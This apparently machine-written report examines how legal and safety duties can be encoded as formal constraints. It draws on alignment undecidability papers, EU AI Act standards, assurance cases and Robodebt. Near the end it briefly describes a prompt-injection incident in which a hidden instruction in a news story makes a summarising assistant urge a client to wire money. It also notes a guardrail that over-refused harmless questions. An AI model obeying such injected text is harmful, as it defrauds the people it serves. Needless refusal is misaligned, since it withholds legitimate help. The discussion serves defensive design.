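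People can share a misreading too, especially if they have the same training or have just agreed on definitions. A useful second encoder is someone likely to make different mistakes, such as a nurse who has used the machine or a lawyer who specialises in the statute.

### What an expert can add

An expert can use information from outside the sentence being encoded. An and colleagues tested this with an airline's refund policy. The policy first refuses refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions elsewhere, including one for passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic encoding included the general rule and the exception but no priority between them, so it treated a passenger being denied boarding on a flight that operated as impossible. A reviewer could recognise the exception and correct the rule.

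The reviewers also found questions that the policy did not answer. It offers a possible refund when a departure is at least five hours late but does not make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify. More translations could reveal that the sentence has two readings, but choosing between them requires someone who knows what the airline intended or has the authority to decide.

After the reviewers spent several hours revising the policy, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 incorrect ones, down from two. With only 18 incorrect answers, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%. The reviewers had also run some of the test questions during the revision.

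Legal experts seldom read formal logic, as Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos note in their work on the GDPR. Back-translation may be most useful for giving them something they can read. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) tested a similar aid for rules about who can access data in the cloud. Their tool writes an English description of what a policy permits, checks it against the policy mathematically, and provides a formal description instead if the English one is too inaccurate. On the hardest part of reviewing a change, it raised people's accuracy from 39% to 93%. Cloud policies are far more regular than statutes, but the result suggests that reviewers should get a checked description along with the code.

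Witt and colleagues set out a fuller review for legislation. The coder reads the provision in the context of the whole Act, considers Parliament's purpose in passing it, and consults earlier judgments. The coder then runs the encoding on the facts of decided cases and compares its results with the courts' decisions. These decisions are the closest legal equivalent to the official answers that exposed the errors in FrodoKEM, though they cover only disputes that went to court. Witt and colleagues had time for only a few of these tests.

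Even a thorough review produces one interpretation, which a court can later reject. Australian courts decide only actual disputes about someone's rights or duties, so they cannot tell a programmer in advance whether an encoding is correct.

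## Whether a finite list of constraints can cover unforeseen harm

A speed limit or a refund rule specifies what it regulates, but safety law also holds manufacturers responsible for harms that no text specifies. Annex I of Regulation 2017/745, as reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, requires medical devices to be "safe and effective" and not to compromise the safety of patients, without listing the ways a device might do so.

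It is tempting to object that a finite list of constraints cannot cover an infinite variety of situations, but this is wrong. The dialysis alarm is a single formula, and it applies to every volume above 400 mL. A formula can also range over people and things:

for every person p, product x and substance s: (p is allergic to s ∧ x contains s) ⇒ do not order x for p

This covers products that nobody has invented yet. It can also catch harms that arise only from a combination of facts. *SEAM* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, uses tasks where neither the instruction nor any single screen is harmful, but the combination is. One page has a fact about the person, another has a fact about the object, and a third connects the two. A formula like the one above would catch the harm that a filter checking one screen at a time would miss, but someone has to think of allergies before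 writing that formula.

### A harm that no variable records

Hall and Eiers describe their dialysis machine with 85 variables. Suppose a new batch of tubing releases a poison into the blood, and none of the variables records what the tubing is made of. Two treatments could then have the same value for every variable, although only one of them poisons the patient. Any formula built from these variables must either permit both treatments, which makes the encoding loose, or forbid both, which makes it strict. Adding more formulas would not fix this without a new variable for the poison, and someone would have to suspect the tubing before adding one.

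Engineers can reduce the problem by constraining an effect instead of its causes, as a circuit breaker does by responding only to the current. The developers of the pain-relief pump forgot that background flow adds to the dose. A limit on the total dose in any hour would have prevented that overdose and any others with causes they had overlooked. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes building such limits into hardware, so that a robot cannot exceed a certain speed or force whatever its software does.

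A missing variable is not always dangerous. Whether it is depends on the task, the environment and the available actions, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. For example, the dialysis requirements can safely omit any mention of running over pedestrians.

### Rice's theorem

Some writers argue that mathematics rules out complete guarantees of safety, often citing a 1951 theorem by Henry Rice about semantic properties, which depend on what a program does rather than how its code is written. "Never silences the alarm" is a semantic property, while "has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not. Rice proved that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

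Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain the idea with a program that defies its own checker. Imagine a checker that can always tell whether a program ever silences the alarm. A programmer could then write a program, Q, that does the following:

1. It runs the checker on Q's own code.
2. If the checker answers "never silences the alarm", Q silences the alarm.
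3. If the checker answers "silences the alarm", Q leaves the alarm alone and stops.

Both answers are wrong, so no such checker can exist.

The theorem still allows a proof that one particular program leaves the alarm alone. It also allows a checker that sometimes fails to reach an answer, as Dafny does with some correct programs. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build AI systems from parts already proved to have the required property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Infinitely many programs can be built this way without a universal checker.

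The guarantee can still be lost later. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, warns that if a developer runs a language model in a loop, the resulting agent might never stop, even if the model itself always does. The paper proposes setting a maximum number of steps.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this approach certifies only one system at a time. He applies Rice's theorem to programs that rewrite themselves to show that no algorithm can always tell whether a program that is safe now will remain safe after its next change. This matters for a system that modifies itself without limit, but much less for a dialysis machine, because the manufacturer can prove each new version safe before releasing it.

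Rice's theorem also requires a property that is already defined. Melo and colleagues likewise assume a "judge" function that labels every output acceptable or unacceptable, and they describe defining this function as the main practical difficulty. The theorem therefore concerns verification, not whether anyone can write an adequate specification of harm.

### The claim that safety is too hard to check

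Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and argues that making AI safe through machine learning is a logical contradiction. One theorem is that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. Roughly, one harmful input is enough to show a system is unsafe, but nobody knows a method that can quickly confirm safety in every case. The proof turns any logical formula into a system that is safe exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables. A formula with 85 true-or-false variables has 2⁸⁵ possible combinations of values, about 39 million billion billion.

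But solvers can still settle individual cases of a problem that is hard in the worst case, as one did for the dialysis model. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment in general, but accepts that these results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Yao defends focusing on the worst case by arguing that a capable system will search for the rare inputs where its rules fail. This concern is reasonable for a powerful agent with internet access, but a pump that reads a few sensors does not search for such inputs.

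Another of Yao's theorems is that safe systems have measure zero among all possible settings of a neural network, so randomly chosen settings would have zero probability of being safe. In the proof sketch, Yao argues that a small change can always make a safe system unsafe, but this is true only of systems at the edge of the safe region. If every alarm threshold from 350 to 400 mL is safe, a threshold of 375 mL remains safe when it moves by 10 mL. Yao also sampled 50,000 policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) met the safety threshold. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but if safe policies had measure zero, the sample should have contained none. The result doesn't refute the theorem either, because the sampled policies were of a simpler kind than the theorem covers.

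Yao calls the argument behind these theorems the Enumeration Paradox. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write down every rule for a task, so they cannot supply examples of every safety rule either. This is persuasive for a rule as broad as "avoid harm", but it does not apply to every safety rule. A developer who cannot write a formula for recognising a tumour can still write one that limits the dose of radiation.

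### The claim that no specification of harm is complete

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that the specification itself must always be incomplete. The argument treats the true answer about harm as a random variable, O, and the specification as another, I. The theorem is:

I(O; I) < H(O)

H(O) is the entropy of O, the average information needed to determine whether something is harmful. I(O; I) is the mutual information, or how much of that information the specification supplies. If half of all cases are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit. A specification that correctly classifies 90% of harmful cases and 90% of harmless ones supplies about 0.53 bits, and a perfect one supplies the full bit. According to the theorem, no specification can be perfect if harm is "external" to it.

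Young derives this partly from the data processing inequality, the law that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. But that law gives only I(O; I) ≤ H(O), which allows the two sides to be equal. Young rules out equality by assuming the conclusion, since the proof takes "external" to mean that harm contains information missing from the specification.

The assumption matters because a specification can fully capture a rule that is external to the machine in the ordinary sense. For example, a doctor might decide that any volume above 400 mL is harmful, and an engineer might copy that rule into the machine.

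The theorem therefore gives regulators no reason to think that every safety duty is impossible to encode. It applies where harm depends on something the specification leaves out, like the poison in the tubing, but the argument about two identical treatments already shows the impossibility in those cases without information theory. The model also assumes that every case has a true answer, so it cannot represent a term whose open texture leaves the answer unsettled.

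*The Specification Trap* (2025) more usefully attributes the weakness to treating a specification as closed, rather than to specification itself. A regulator who keeps the list open can add a missing poison after the first reports of illness, but too late to protect the first patients.

### Gaps in contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied the same difficulty in contracts for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete but does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

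Some situations are missing from a contract because nobody thought of them, and others because covering them would cost too much. The parties may also omit a condition because no court could verify it. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a court decide when more is known.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a human worker, both rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. When a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward does not cover vases. The worker walks around it, knowing that the contract includes implied terms, which courts and social norms supply, and that breaking the vase could mean paying for it or losing the job.

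The programmer could add a rule about vases, but the next obstacle may be something else. A general rule to disturb the surroundings as little as possible does not work either, because the boxes might contain equipment that injured patients urgently need. In that case nobody would mind a broken vase, though they might if the vase were sacred to those patients.

In device law, the general duty to be safe works rather like an implied term. It gives a manufacturer a reason to investigate the tubing even though no rule mentions it. If software defined compliance as meeting a list of constraints, that reason would disappear. The list could even make matters worse, because a manufacturer whose approval depends only on measured harms has an incentive to neglect the others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economic research on a similar problem with teachers, who may neglect creative problem-solving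 if their pay depends on test scores.

But a court usually fills a gap months or years after the event, while a machine has to act immediately. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would like AI systems to consult social norms as the worker does. This might work well, but it would rely on a model's judgement about the norms rather than a fixed list of constraints. Their argument is also about what people can foresee with reasonable effort, so it is weaker for a machine that does one job in a controlled setting.

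### Forbidding whatever nobody has shown to be safe

The best reply to all these arguments is that the engineer can list the behaviours that someone has shown to be safe and forbid everything else, instead of listing harms. This automatically forbids any unforeseen behaviour.

In the simplified dialysis alarm, the requirement permits 22 of the 24 states. Suppose reviewers have so far shown that 15 of the 22 are safe. An encoding that permits only those 15 has no missed violations but seven wrongful refusals. It remains strict until the reviewers have approved all 22.

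*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a foolproof list of unacceptable behaviours could be exponentially long. It suggests a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action if the action is too likely to violate any plausible interpretation of the safety specification. For example, if the threshold is 1% and the chances of violating three interpretations are 0.1%, 0.4% and 3%, the guardrail would block the action because of the third.

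Whether the refusals are acceptable depends on their consequences. A company that refuses to make an unfamiliar DNA sequence loses an order, which is a small loss if it avoids making a pathogen. The mental-health guardrail had a greater downside because it blocked 16% of replies to mostly harmless questions.

Reversing the default stops behaviours that nobody has examined, but it can still permit an examined behaviour that causes an unsuspected harm. Reviewers can test only for harms they have thought of, so they might have approved the tubing before anyone knew about the poison.

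### When doing nothing also harms

A system that refuses an action has to do something else. Melo and colleagues propose a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with an acceptable one, and they assume that an acceptable output exists for every input. A chatbot can usually satisfy this assumption by declining to answer. A dialysis machine can stop its pump when it detects air, but a patient whose kidneys have failed cannot go without treatment for long.

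Suppose a rule permits an action only if the risk of serious harm is at most 1%. For a particular patient, treatment carries a 3% risk and withholding it carries a 20% risk. If the rule applies to both choices, a solver will find no permitted action. If the rule exempts inaction, it permits only withholding treatment, which is the more dangerous choice.

Another approach is to judge each choice against the alternatives. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) discusses an automated car that steers into a fence and injures its passenger, who would have suffered worse injuries if the car had done nothing. By the manufacturer's reasoning, steering into the fence was therefore not strictly harmful. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) measures harm with a formula that is roughly:

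harm = max(0, min(default, value of alternative) − value of outcome)

Each value measures how good an outcome is for the person, and the default is a baseline for what counts as normal. In an example where treatment is withheld, the outcome has a value of 0.3, whereas treatment would have had a value of 0.8.

| Baseline | Default | Harm from withholding treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients normally receive treatment | 0.8 | 0.5 |
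| Patients normally go untreated | 0.3 | 0 |

The formula is short and applies to any number of cases, but whether it classifies withholding treatment as harmful depends on the baseline used. To choose that baseline, someone has to decide what care a patient is entitled to expect.

### Duties to search and to weigh

Some safety duties require people to look for harms. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and medical device law has a similar duty. Device manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. They identify hazards, estimate how likely and severe the resulting harm would be, reduce the risk, and keep checking new information after the device goes on sale.

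The duty to search looks easy to write as a formula:

for every hazard h: h is reasonably foreseeable ⇒ h is in the risk file

A program can read the risk file, but the formula also applies to hazards that are not in it. A person has to think of a missing hazard and then judge whether the manufacturer should have thought of it too. Yao argues that safety engineering depends on listing every credible way a system can fail, and that this is impossible for AI. The law requires less. A manufacturer can comply without predicting a harm that no competent engineer would have foreseen, but it must act when evidence of the harm appears.

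Device law also requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which under Annex I means without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. A fixed limit on each harm can give a different result, as three programs for dosing an anticoagulant illustrate. The figures are invented, and the programs are assumed to benefit patients equally. The limits are 20 serious bleeds and 40 serious clots a year per 1,000 patients, and the weighted total counts a clot as twice as bad as a bleed.

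| Program | Bleeds | Clots | Fixed limits | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 38 | Pass | 18 + 2 × 38 = 94 |
| B | 22 | 10 | Fail | 22 + 2 × 10 = 42 |
| C | 10 | 45 | Fail | 10 + 2 × 45 = 100 |

The fixed limits permit only program A, although program B causes less than half as much weighted harm. B causes four more bleeds than A but 28 fewer clots, so it is better unless a bleed is more than seven times as bad as a clot.

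Raising the limit on bleeds to 22 would let B pass. But it would also allow a program with 22 bleeds and 40 clots, whose weighted total of 102 is worse than any in the table. Separate limits cannot account for a large reduction in one harm that outweighs a small increase in the other.

An engineer can encode the weighing as a single constraint:

bleeds + 2 × clots ≤ 60

This permits B and forbids A and C. But neither the 2 nor the 60 comes from the law. A patient who has already had a dangerous bleed might reasonably want a different weight, and choosing one for everybody is a medical and ethical decision.

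Even with agreed weights, a total below 60 would not satisfy a duty to reduce risk as far as possible. Like the AI Act's duty to be "as resilient as possible", it depends on the other designs available:

there is no available design with less risk and an equal or better benefit-risk ratio

Suppose a new program causes 21 bleeds and eight clots, for a total of 37. If manufacturers can adopt it without losing any benefit, program B may no longer meet the duty, even though B itself has not changed. According to the preamble to Regulation 2017/746, on EUR-Lex, manufacturers must take account of "the generally acknowledged state of the art", so the comparison changes with medical knowledge. A solver can compare B with any design on a list, but someone has to keep adding new designs and decide which are practical.

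EU law caps the risk of some products that have no medical benefit to weigh against it, such as certain brain stimulators sold for non-medical purposes. According to an EU regulation reproduced on the website Lexploria, these products must present either no risk or no more than the maximum acceptable risk. Once an authority has set that maximum, an engineer can write it as a threshold for each risk the authority has identified.

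## Using a partial encoding as evidence of compliance

A set of constraints that leaves out part of a requirement can still identify some violations. For example, an encoding of the AI Act's log-keeping duty might contain only the six-month minimum. A provider who passes this check may still have broken the law, but one who deletes the logs after five months has broken it unless another law allows the earlier deletion.

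If an encoding is stricter than the requirement in some places and looser in none, a system that passes it complies, but a system that fails it may also comply. For example, if engineers test a dialysis machine against an alarm limit of 350 mL when the requirement is 400 mL, a machine that passes also meets the requirement, and one that fails may still meet it.

| Encoding | The system passes | The system fails |
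|---|---|---|
| Loose but not strict | It may still break the requirement | It breaks the requirement |
| Strict but not loose | It meets the requirement | It may still meet the requirement |
| Loose and strict | Nothing certain | Nothing certain |

A report that a system "passed" is hard to interpret unless it also states whether the encoding is too strict or too loose. Most encodings of broad safety duties are too loose, so a pass should be supported by other evidence.

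### An assurance case for a dosing assistant

An assurance case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) recommends that AI providers build one, link each claim to its evidence and state the risk that remains. The paper argues that engineers cannot yet explain the inner workings of many AI systems well enough to prove them safe, so the evidence has to combine tests, statistics and argument.

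Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, give a short specification that can serve as a starting point. It covers an AI agent that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's chart and may suggest doses. It has three main rules:

- Every suggested dose must cite at least one source from an approved pharmacology collection, in a version from the last quarter of 2025 or later.
- Information about one patient must never appear in queries from a session about another.
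- Before suggesting a dose, the software must check the patient's allergies and current medicines for known conflicts, and block the suggestion if it finds one.

The assurance case below is this report's own, and its test results are invented. Kumar and Jha do not build one from these rules. The case's main claim is that the assistant is safe enough to suggest doses to doctors on adult wards, who make the final decision.

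| Claim | Support | Evidence | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every suggestion cites an approved source | Proved | A proof about the program that releases suggestions | Whether the source supports the dose |
| No suggestion conflicts with an allergy or medicine on the chart, according to the hospital's table | Proved | A proof about the same program | Gaps in the chart and errors in the table |
| The cited source supports the dose | Measured | Pharmacists checked 300 random suggestions and found no errors | Drugs too rare to appear in the sample |
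| Instructions hidden in chart notes do not change a dose | Measured | 500 attacks, none successful | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Doctors get enough information to reject a wrong dose | Judged | The head of pharmacy signed this after a trial on two wards | Night shifts, which the trial left out |
| The benefits justify the remaining risk | Judged | The medical director signed and dated this | Disagreement among equally qualified doctors |

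Each measured claim should include its uncertainty as well as its result. After 300 checks without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. If the assistant makes 200 suggestions a day, that rate would mean two wrong doses a day. The medical director needs this figure because "no errors found" sounds much safer.

Writing the case also draws attention to what the specification omits. The specification covers allergies and current medicines but not kidney function, which affects the safe dose of many drugs. Both proofs could therefore succeed even if the assistant suggested a full dose for a patient with failing kidneys. The hospital could add a rule, or it could record the gap, name someone responsible for it and not use the assistant for such patients in the meantime. The privacy rule, read literally, covers queries but not answers, so the assistant could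 still mention the wrong patient in a reply.

The argument that joins the six claims to the main one has this form:

(all six claims are true ∧ nothing important is missing) ⇒ safe enough

No solver can establish that nothing important is missing, so someone has to judge, and the provider, who usually writes the case, has an interest in concluding that nothing is. An independent assessor can help, but Bisconti and Galisai note that assessors first need a shared template and vocabulary to challenge such arguments, and that these will take time to develop. They also suggest that standards could require providers to publish a list of the functions they have evaluated and the interactions they have not yet tested, with a schedule for testing them. The list would show part of what the encoding leaves out.

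### The presumption of conformity

Under EU law, some finite lists of checks have legal effect. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. According to the Commission's request for standards to support the AI Act, Article 40 of the Act means that a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, and begins only when the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. Before publication, the Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the Act, according to its *General FAQ*.

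These standards are written in ordinary prose, not formulas. The word "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and an annex lists which clause supports which provision of the law. An auditor can check the clauses one by one, so a standard is much like a partial encoding written for people. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague annex weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

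The first standard to support the Act was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, adopted it on July 12, 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on October 14, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), CEN and CENELEC's announcement, says that the standard "changes everything".

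The annex in CEN and CENELEC's draft standard, *prEN 18286* (2025), covers most of Article 17 of the EU AI Act (quality management), along with Article 72 (monitoring after sale) and one sentence of Article 11 (documentation). It covers risk management only if the provider also has a system that complies with Article 9. If the final annex is similar, a provider can follow every clause of the standard without gaining a presumption that its AI system is accurate enough.

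Other standards were planned for risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The Commission must still review a finished standard and publish its reference in the Official Journal before the standard creates a presumption of conformity.

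Even a full set of standards may leave the hardest terms undefined. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards for the methods and a separate profile for each sector's thresholds. Until a sector has its profile, the threshold declared by the provider would presumably apply.

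The presumption can also fail. It works like the British Nationality Act's rule on abandoned babies, under which the conclusion stands until someone shows the contrary. The provider still has to comply with the Act itself, and the standard only changes who has to produce evidence. Anyone who thinks a standard or a system falls short has several routes:

- A national authority can find that a system breaks the Act despite following the standard, and Article 79 lets it blame a shortcoming in the standard.
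- Under Article 82, an authority can require action on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.
- A member state or the European Parliament can object formally to a standard under the EU's standardisation regulation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. The presumption ends when the reference goes.

All three routes depend on a public body taking action. People affected by a system have less influence, and they may not know how the experts settled a disputed clause. On November 27, 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). According to the Ombudsman, the complainant had questioned the Commission before filing the complaint about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their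 AI committee. This matters for the encoding because those experts decide much of what words such as "appropriate" will mean in practice.

### Official code alongside the law

Harmonised standards leave each provider to write its own software checks, but some proposals would have the state publish the code. At present, agencies and suppliers translate the same law into code separately. Interoperable Europe's *Rules as Code* (2025), a document on an EU platform for digital public services, says the decisive interpretations made in that translation often stay hidden.

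In the OECD working paper *Cracking the Code*, Mohun and Roberts (2020) proposed that governments write an official machine-readable version of some rules alongside the text, from the start of drafting. They left open what legal status the code would have, who would manage its versions and how anyone would find and correct its errors. An Austrian initiative listed in the OECD's *Global AI Initiative Database* also favours writing the formal version during law-making, so that it captures the intent of the text "exactly".

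In July 2026 the OECD opened a consultation on a version of the idea with firmer limits. The OECD defines "law as code" as machine-executable versions of law already in force, which the state authorises and shares as public infrastructure. The legal text remains binding, and the code does not change the law, affect its interpretation or decide individual cases. The code must also keep discretionary elements visible instead of turning them into fixed rules.

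A team that finds a gap while a bill is still a draft can ask the drafters to close it, whereas a team that encodes law in force can only report it. If Sadri had encoded the British Nationality Act before Parliament passed it, someone could have asked what should happen to an abandoned baby whose parents later turn up. But two official versions written together can conflict, and a court then needs to know which one prevails. The OECD consultation specifies this in advance.

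Its further claim that law as code will eliminate the gap between legal text and practical application is less convincing. Whoever writes an official program for speeding tickets must interpret the law to determine whether 40 seconds above the limit is one offence or 40, and the gap remains if they leave that question to each police force. Official code can be neutral only where the text already settles the answer. Elsewhere, a rule that the text "remains binding" protects people only if someone compares the code with the text and acts on any difference.

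### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when nobody with enough authority does so. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Under social security law, a person's payment for a fortnight depended on their income in that fortnight. The scheme instead used average income over a longer period, often a year.

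A simplified example with invented figures shows how the encoded rule departed from the law. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, and never below zero. The table gives the total entitlement for two fortnights.

| Earnings in each fortnight | Entitlement by law | Entitlement by averaging | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$500, A$500 | A$600 | A$600 | None |
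| A$200, A$800 | A$600 | A$600 | None |
| A$0, A$2,000 | A$500 | A$100 | A false debt of A$400 |
| A$0, A$200 | A$950 | A$1,000 | A real debt of A$50 can go unnoticed |

Averaging works for steady earnings and for some uneven ones. It fails when a person earns too much in one fortnight to receive any payment, because the program counts the surplus as income in a fortnight when they earned nothing. In the bottom row it errs in the opposite direction, so the rule is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. A tester who tried only people with regular jobs would have found neither error.

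The software did what its designers wanted, and it would have been possible to prove that it averaged correctly. But in late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The government announced the scheme in its May 2015 budget anyway, without changing the law. In March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal decided that averaging could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, and the scheme continued. In August 2018 a draft opinion from an outside law firm also found the method unlawful, but officials left it as a draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a Federal Court case.

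Correction therefore came almost five years after the original legal advice. The statute remained binding and public throughout, but the only version of the law that mattered to most recipients was the one in the demand letter.

### What explicit rules still offer

Robodebt's averaging rule was easy to refute once people could see it, because one person with irregular earnings was enough to disprove it. An unwritten habit shared by hundreds of caseworkers would have been harder to identify, let alone disprove. The Royal Commission made a related recommendation that agencies let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions.

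Writing a rule formally can also reveal a problem before it harms anyone, or at least before a court finds it. This happened with the French family benefits program and with the mental-health chatbot's rule on self-injury, which is now a clause that another clinician can dispute. When a language model instead makes a judgement afresh in each conversation, there is no fixed clause to dispute.

Consistency is a more doubtful gain. A program treats people with the same recorded facts alike, which protects them from a caseworker's mood or prejudice, but it also repeats a mistake in every case. A shared official encoding adds to this risk. Interoperable Europe's main complaint is that separate teams interpret the same law differently, but those differences are also a useful warning. The differences among 52 programs for one speed limit revealed a question that the road sign did not answer, and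 a single official program would have hidden it. Governments could keep both the consistency and the warning by having two teams encode a law independently and publishing one version only after lawyers have resolved the differences.

Interoperable Europe suggests a sensible division of labour for that work. Lawyers and policy staff would set the basic requirements for compliance tests and accept or reject the results, while technical staff would write the tests. Lawyers would remain accountable for what the code did without needing to read it.

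### Keeping the constraints current

An assurance case describes one version of a system and one version of its rules, and both change. Kumar and Jha argue that AI developers manage these changes badly. In their survey of current practice, the rules for an AI agent were typically instructions in a prompt, which individual engineers edited as needed without review or a version history. They propose treating a specification as infrastructure, with an owner, a procedure for approving changes, a way to retire old rules and a policy on how long to keep records.

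After an incident, an investigator should be able to follow two links:

log entry → version number → text of that version and the authority responsible for it

Suppose the dosing assistant suggests a dangerous dose under version 3 of its rules, and the hospital has since moved to version 5. To be sure which rules applied, an investigator needs a version number in the log entry and a saved copy of version 3. Inspectors checking legal compliance also need old versions because they have to apply the law as it stood at the time. For example, a check of a sale on December 1, 2026, should not use the EU's ban on generators of non-consensual intimate images, which took effect a day later.

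The specification for the dosing assistant names a clinical safety committee as its authority. The medical director and the head of information security must approve any new version, and the hospital keeps audit records for seven years. However, the specification has no review date, and one of its rules will become outdated. A source from the 2025 collection will still satisfy "2025 or later" in 2032, even if doctors have abandoned the dose it recommends. An annual review would catch this eventually, but if a new safety warning came out the day after a review, nobody would consider it for a year. Bisconti and Galisai would therefore update the assurance case whenever developers retrain the model, the data sources change or the system operates under new conditions. They want providers to decide beforehand which changes require a new evaluation. An amended law, a court ruling or a serious incident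 should probably trigger one too.

Incidents also lead to new rules. Kumar and Jha imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant summarises news for client briefings. An attacker hides an instruction in a news story, the assistant drafts an email urging a client to wire money, and a busy manager sends it. They propose a rule that allows news to inform a summary but not to produce content that recommends an action to the user. They say software can check this rule mechanically, but a person or program still has to decide whether a sentence "recommends" an action. The rule might also block a legitimate report that a regulator is urging customers to change their passwords. Rules written after an incident therefore need the same tests of faithfulness as the original set.

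Deciding who can change or suspend a system deserves as much care as writing its rules. In the Robodebt case, some people understood the error but had no power to stop the program, and those with that power did not use it. A hospital could let any senior pharmacist suspend the dosing assistant immediately, while only the committee could relax a rule. Suspension does little harm here because doctors can return to their usual references, but the same arrangement would suit a dialysis machine poorly in the middle of a treatment.

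There is little evidence yet on how well such procedures work for AI. Kumar and Jha are building a prototype, CARMA, for agents that organise business data. It already links each decision to a version of the specification, but they have not reported any test results. Business data is also easier to describe in formal rules than a patient is.
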